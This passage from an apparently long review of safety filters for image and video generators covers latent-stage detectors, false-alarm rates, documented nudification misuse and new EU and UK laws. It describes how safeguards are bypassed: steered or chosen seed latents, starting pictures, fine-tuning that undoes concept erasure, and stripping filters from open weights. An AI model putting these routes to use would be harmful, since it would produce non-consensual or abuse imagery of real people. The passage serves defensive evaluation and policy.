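| 1 | 1 | 95% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| 3 | All | 91% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | All | 87% | 95% | 75% | 93% |
| 10 | All | 84% | 99% | 69% | 95% |
| 20 | 60% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 87% |

If LVD decides after one denoising step, it stops many safe videos. Requiring a unanimous "unsafe" vote over more steps protects safe videos but lets more unsafe ones through, because one mistaken "safe" vote clears them. By step 20, the estimates are good enough for a rule that doesn't require unanimity to work well, but 40% of the denoising is already done. VideoCrafter's videos are harder to judge because the early estimates don't show recognisable objects.

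The paper's main result is an accuracy of about 90% with a tenfold reduction in computation. The reduction comes from stopping after 5 steps instead of 50, at which point accuracy was 91% for MagicTime and the third model, AnimateDiff, but 84% for VideoCrafter. The tenfold figure applies only to videos that LVD stops, and it excludes the computation needed to decode and classify the estimates. Training also takes a lot of work, since the team built 250 classifiers per video model, one for each combination of 50 steps and five kinds of unsafe content.

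InGuard checks each image only once, about halfway through generation. Its team tested it on five current flow-matching models, looking for pornography, gore and five copyrighted cartoon characters. They also trained the same type of network to judge finished images, which makes this the fairest available comparison between checking midway and checking at the end.

| Generator | Steps done at the check | F1 compared with the finished-image check | Safe pictures flagged, finished image | Safe pictures flagged, latent |
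|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 | −0.26 points | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 of 10 | −0.83 points | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 5 of 10 | −0.90 points | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5 of 10 | −0.38 points | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| InternVL-U | 9 of 20 | −1.71 points | 7.3% | 7.8% |

The latent check was slightly worse on every model, but it skipped 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps for each picture it stopped. Generators that need fewer steps have fewer to skip, and a one-step model such as SD-Turbo cannot be stopped early.

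### What false alarms do at realistic rates

Tests like InGuard's contain far more unsafe material than a typical service would see. Without any safeguard, the five generators in the InGuard tests produced unsafe pictures for about half the prompts. When unsafe requests are rare, a much larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches 90% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 98% in a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. For half its flags to be correct when 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of safe requests.

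The saving in computation shrinks too. This detector stops about 2.1% of all requests, so even a check after a tenth of the steps would save only about 1.9% of the total denoising, nearly all of it by abandoning safe images.

The false-alarm rates in the InGuard table are higher than the 2% in this example. They may overstate the problem for everyday use, because the test deliberately includes harmless prompts that come close to unsafe content. The complete InGuard system blocks the most explicit prompts, changes the text embeddings of moderately risky ones to try to get a safe picture, and checks the latent afterwards. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6–4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3–10.6% for a conventional pair of prompt and image filters, and was at least as safe. The improvement probably comes from treating risky prompts less harshly rather than from the latent detector,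 which flagged more safe pictures than the image classifier did.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (May 2026) makes false alarms less disruptive by blurring part of the picture instead of refusing the request. The software scores the prompt's embedding against groups of harmful and harmless prompts. If the score indicates that the prompt may be harmful, the software generates the complete picture but doesn't show it to the user. It encodes the picture as a latent, divides the latent into patches and adds noise to one patch at a time. If noise in a patch makes the decoded picture much less similar to the suspected harmful concept, the software blurs that area. The user still gets the rest of the picture, and someone probing the filter no longer gets a clear yes or no after each attempt.

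On four sets of hostile or sexual prompts, the method removed 96.7–99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector had counted in the original model's pictures. But at the default setting, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker still classified 14–20% of the results as harmful. On ordinary captions, the pictures matched the text almost as well as before, scoring 24.45 compared with 24.56. The paper doesn't report how often harmless prompts trigger the blur. The method doesn't save any denoising steps, because it needs the complete picture to find the area to blur.

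### Keeping the check on the finished image

In Pang and colleagues' comparison, a filter for finished videos caught 98% of MagicTime's unsafe clips but passed only 56% of the safe ones, far fewer than LVD, the early check. This probably reflects a badly calibrated filter rather than an advantage of checking early, because a finished video contains at least as much visible evidence as an early estimate. The InGuard comparison, in which the finished-image check was slightly better, is more convincing.

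The two checks can also work together. When Pang and colleagues gave LVD's first three steps and the finished-video filter equal weight, the combination passed 95% of MagicTime's safe videos and caught 90% of the unsafe ones. A service could also use the early check only to choose pictures for closer inspection, but it would have to finish generating those pictures and would lose the computation saved by stopping early.

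A check of the finished image is still needed to catch unsafe content that appears after the early check. Neither check catches harms the classifier hasn't learned to recognise. LVD caught 78–98% of sexual deepfakes of five well-known people, but it was detecting the sexual content, so a convincing deepfake of someone in an everyday scene might pass.

### Would it catch latent steering?

A detector that checks only the estimated picture could, in principle, catch unsafe content whether it comes from a disguised prompt, a learned embedding, a chosen seed latent, a starting image or altered activations, provided the content is visible by the time of the check. LVD, FlowGuard and InGuard's latent detector all work this way. Disciplined Diffusion relies on a prompt score, which would have nothing to detect if the prompt were empty and the latent altered.

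A detector that reads the generator's internals can still depend on the prompt. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion v1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. It was right 91% of the time on plain prompts and 94% on disguised ones, though it had trained only on plain prompts. But the team took its unsafe examples from I2P and its safe ones from everyday photo captions, and labelled them by source instead of checking each picture. Many I2P prompts produce harmless pictures, as the SLD tests showed, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the kind of prompt instead of unsafe content. If so, it could miss an unsafe picture steered from a harmless prompt.

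After 20 steps, LVD also caught 91–99% of the unsafe videos generated from disguised prompts. However, those prompts were designed to get past other filters, not LVD.

In the test closest to latent steering, Pang and colleagues had two video models animate 200 unsafe images and reused the classifiers they had trained on videos made from text. After 20 steps, with 60% of the votes required to flag a video, LVD caught 97% of VideoCrafter's unsafe videos and 87% of AnimateDiff's. When all 20 votes had to agree, the rate for AnimateDiff fell to 21%, compared with 74% for videos made from text. Some of the classifiers had evidently learned features specific to text-based generation. Lowering the requirement to 30% of the votes raised detection to 98%, but in the earlier text-based test, LVD passed only 59% of AnimateDiff's safe videos at that setting.

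None of these tests used deliberately chosen seed latents, seed latents recovered by inversion, or deliberately shifted activations. Such latents can have unusual statistics, as the energy measurements for TINA+ showed, and a classifier trained on ordinary generations might misjudge them. Editing software also often starts from a partly noised picture and skips the early steps, in which case a check tied to step 5 would never run. The software should instead schedule the check by the amount of noise left in the latent.

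## Who can reach the latent space, and what observed misuse shows

Guidance and latent detectors work only if someone runs them. A company that offers its generator through a website runs them on its own computers, where users can't remove them. People who download the weights run the generator themselves and can leave these safeguards out. Some hosted services let users influence the latent indirectly, because they accept pictures as well as text and the software turns each picture into a latent.

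### Three kinds of access

| Control | Hosted, text only | Hosted, text and pictures | Open weights at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Remains | Remains, but a picture can supply what the model never learned | Remains until someone trains the model on new pictures |
| Edited weights | Remain, though some wordings and seeds get past them | Remain, but a starting picture may bypass them | User can bypass them with a chosen latent or undo them by fine-tuning |
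| Prompt filter | Remains | Remains, but doesn't check the picture | User can remove it |
| Guidance | Remains | Remains | User can remove it |
| Latent detector | Remains | Remains | User can remove it |
| Finished-image check | Remains | Remains | User can remove it |

On a text-only service, the user writes the prompt and the service randomly samples the initial latent. Repeated requests give the user more chances of getting a harmful image, but the provider sees every request and can suspend the account.

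A starting picture gives the user more influence, especially if the service adds little noise to it before denoising begins. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.64 at the starting point, each number in the latent keeps 0.8 of its original value, with the noise scaled by 0.6. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.04, each number keeps only 0.2, with the noise scaled by 0.98. A photograph of a church would largely determine the result in the first case and leave a faint trace in the second. A provider can therefore limit the picture's influence by requiring more noise, but the edits will then look less like the original. More noise doesn't help with editing models that refer to a clean copy of the picture's latent alongside the noise.

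Uploading a picture still gives a user much less control than white-box access, because the user can't set the latent's values directly or see the encoder's output. Li and colleagues used altered pictures to revive erased concepts in 45–86% of attempts, but they needed white-box access to the model, so a hosted service would probably be harder to attack this way. The more ordinary problem is that a photograph already shows a person's face and body. The model doesn't need to know who the person is, so erasing a celebrity's name from the weights offers little protection. The provider has to check the uploaded picture too, as OpenAI does.

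### What stays in a downloaded file

Guidance, detectors and prompt filters are separate programs or extra sampling steps, and the generator works without them. A user who downloads the model can remove them without knowing anything about latent space. Data filters and weight edits are different because they affect the downloaded weights themselves.

Editing a trained model can work better on ordinary prompts than filtering its training data. In the ESD team's nudity test, Stable Diffusion v1.4 edited with ESD-u produced about a third as many explicit images as v2.0, whose developers had filtered the training data. But an edit may be easier to undo. Liu and Zhang restored erased objects within minutes, in some tests without any new images. If filtering kept a concept out of the training data entirely, the user can't restore it and has to teach it to the model from examples.

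According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, offenders train off-the-shelf models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to others. Data filters and weight edits can make such training harder but can't prevent it. They mainly limit what people can get from an unmodified model.

### Misuse that needed no latent access

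Hosting a model makes it possible to enforce safeguards, but someone has to add them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also offers "Spaces", web pages where anyone can run a model without installing it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model to review the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, typically with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The review could have missed checks built into the model itself or into an outside service that the Space calls.

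The capability test used a different sample, the nine leading models behind the site's image-editing Spaces. The team gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one short, plain request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied. The test was too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that no special technique was necessary. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

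To find out what people ask for, the team also set up image-editing Spaces that logged each request and returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones (about 61% of all submissions) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content, but it may not be one. Someone who got an error may have tried again in different words, which would count as a new submission, and people mainstream services have turned away may be more likely to try an unfamiliar Space. The team also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

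In a letter dated 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face what review it had applied before such tools became public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hugging Face supplies the computers for Spaces, so it could add checks that the Spaces' authors leave out.

Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's social network X, is a hosted service whose users never manipulate latents directly. Its image feature became very popular on 29 December 2025, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit pictures on X with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January. The estimate is based on a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million, of which an AI classifier labelled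 12,995 as sexualised.

With a sample that large, sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The definition matters much more. It includes realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so the figure of 3 million is not a count of fake nudes. The researchers had neither the prompts nor the original pictures, so they couldn't tell how many images were edits of real photographs or how many of the people shown had consented. Their estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

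The operator limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January. The count ends before both changes, so it doesn't show whether they worked. The operator could change the service for everyone at once, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

### Use that leaves no public record

Both cases were unusually easy to observe because Grok's pictures appeared on a public network and Bouchaud and Semenzin ran the Spaces they logged. Someone who runs a model at home sends no requests to a provider and may never share the pictures. Even when a picture surfaces, investigators may not be able to tell whether its maker typed a prompt, fine-tuned the model or searched for a seed latent. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses latent steering in private.

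Downloads give a rough idea of the scale of home use. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 model variants that depict identifiable people and are free to download from two popular sites. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per variant, but each download may lead to anywhere from zero to thousands of images.

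Deleting a model variant from a website doesn't remove copies held elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face after another site had banned them.

These variants may also explain why latent steering might be rare even where nobody monitors use. Someone who wants pictures of a particular person can download a model that already makes them, which is much easier than searching the latent space of an erased model. This explanation is a guess, and it would be weaker if such variants were harder to find.

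The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse imagery, reports that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Such a count can show that the problem is growing, but it covers only images that someone found and doesn't show how people made them.

### Rules for tools and for pictures

An EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The new text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a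 company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban extends beyond products built for this purpose. The provisional agreement from May also covered systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Both suit a hosted service, but users can remove them from a downloaded model, so it is less clear what would be adequate for open weights. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

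In July, Stan argued that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. The ban's wording seems broader, since a working Space could well be an "AI system", but how it applies to a bare file of weights is less clear. Enforcement has barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

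Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has separate rules for tools and pictures. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the consent of the person shown. A host that stores someone else's tool commits no offence if it didn't know what the tool was and removed it promptly on finding out. This offence doesn't cover possession, but the Act's separate offence for generators of child abuse images does. That offence has a maximum sentence of five years and was not yet in force in August 2026.

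The Act gives social platforms and search services 48 hours to act on a picture after the person shown, or their representative, reports it. Platforms must take down the picture and any copies they identify, and search services must stop showing it. A provider can decline if it considers that the picture is not an illegally shared intimate image or that the person reporting it has no standing to do so. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 also gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request, and it covers AI-made images. These duties apply only to pictures that someone has shared, so they don't cover those the maker keeps private.

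### Why testing is itself restricted

Testers can check whether a model can still produce a type of image by trying to generate one, but doing this for child abuse imagery can be a crime. In the UK, making or possessing such an image is illegal even if it is entirely synthetic, so a successful test would produce illegal material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that companies also face legal obstacles when testing for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

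Researchers on concept erasure therefore use substitutes such as adult nudity, everyday objects and painting styles. Their results may not transfer to abuse images, since Shi and colleagues' audit recovered some of these substitutes far more often than others. Some of the most revealing tests would create a further legal problem. Inversion and learned embeddings both start from pictures of the concept, so a tester would have to possess abuse images before generating anything.

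Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act has let the government create a defence for authorised testers. Ministers must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorise each tester. They can attach conditions, charge fees and make breaches punishable by a fine. As of August, the Act contained only the power to create the defence, and testers can't rely on it until regulations take effect.

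The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announcement gives AI developers and the IWF as examples of organisations that could qualify for the planned defence, which would permit testing but not require it. The children's charity NSPCC supports the plan but wants testing to be mandatory, according to The Decoder.

AISI expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, especially open-weight models on private computers, and warns that checks before release can't fully prevent this. Authorised testers who only type prompts will learn what a user of a text-only service could obtain. If the model's weights will be public, testers would also need to try chosen latents, learned embeddings and fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same.
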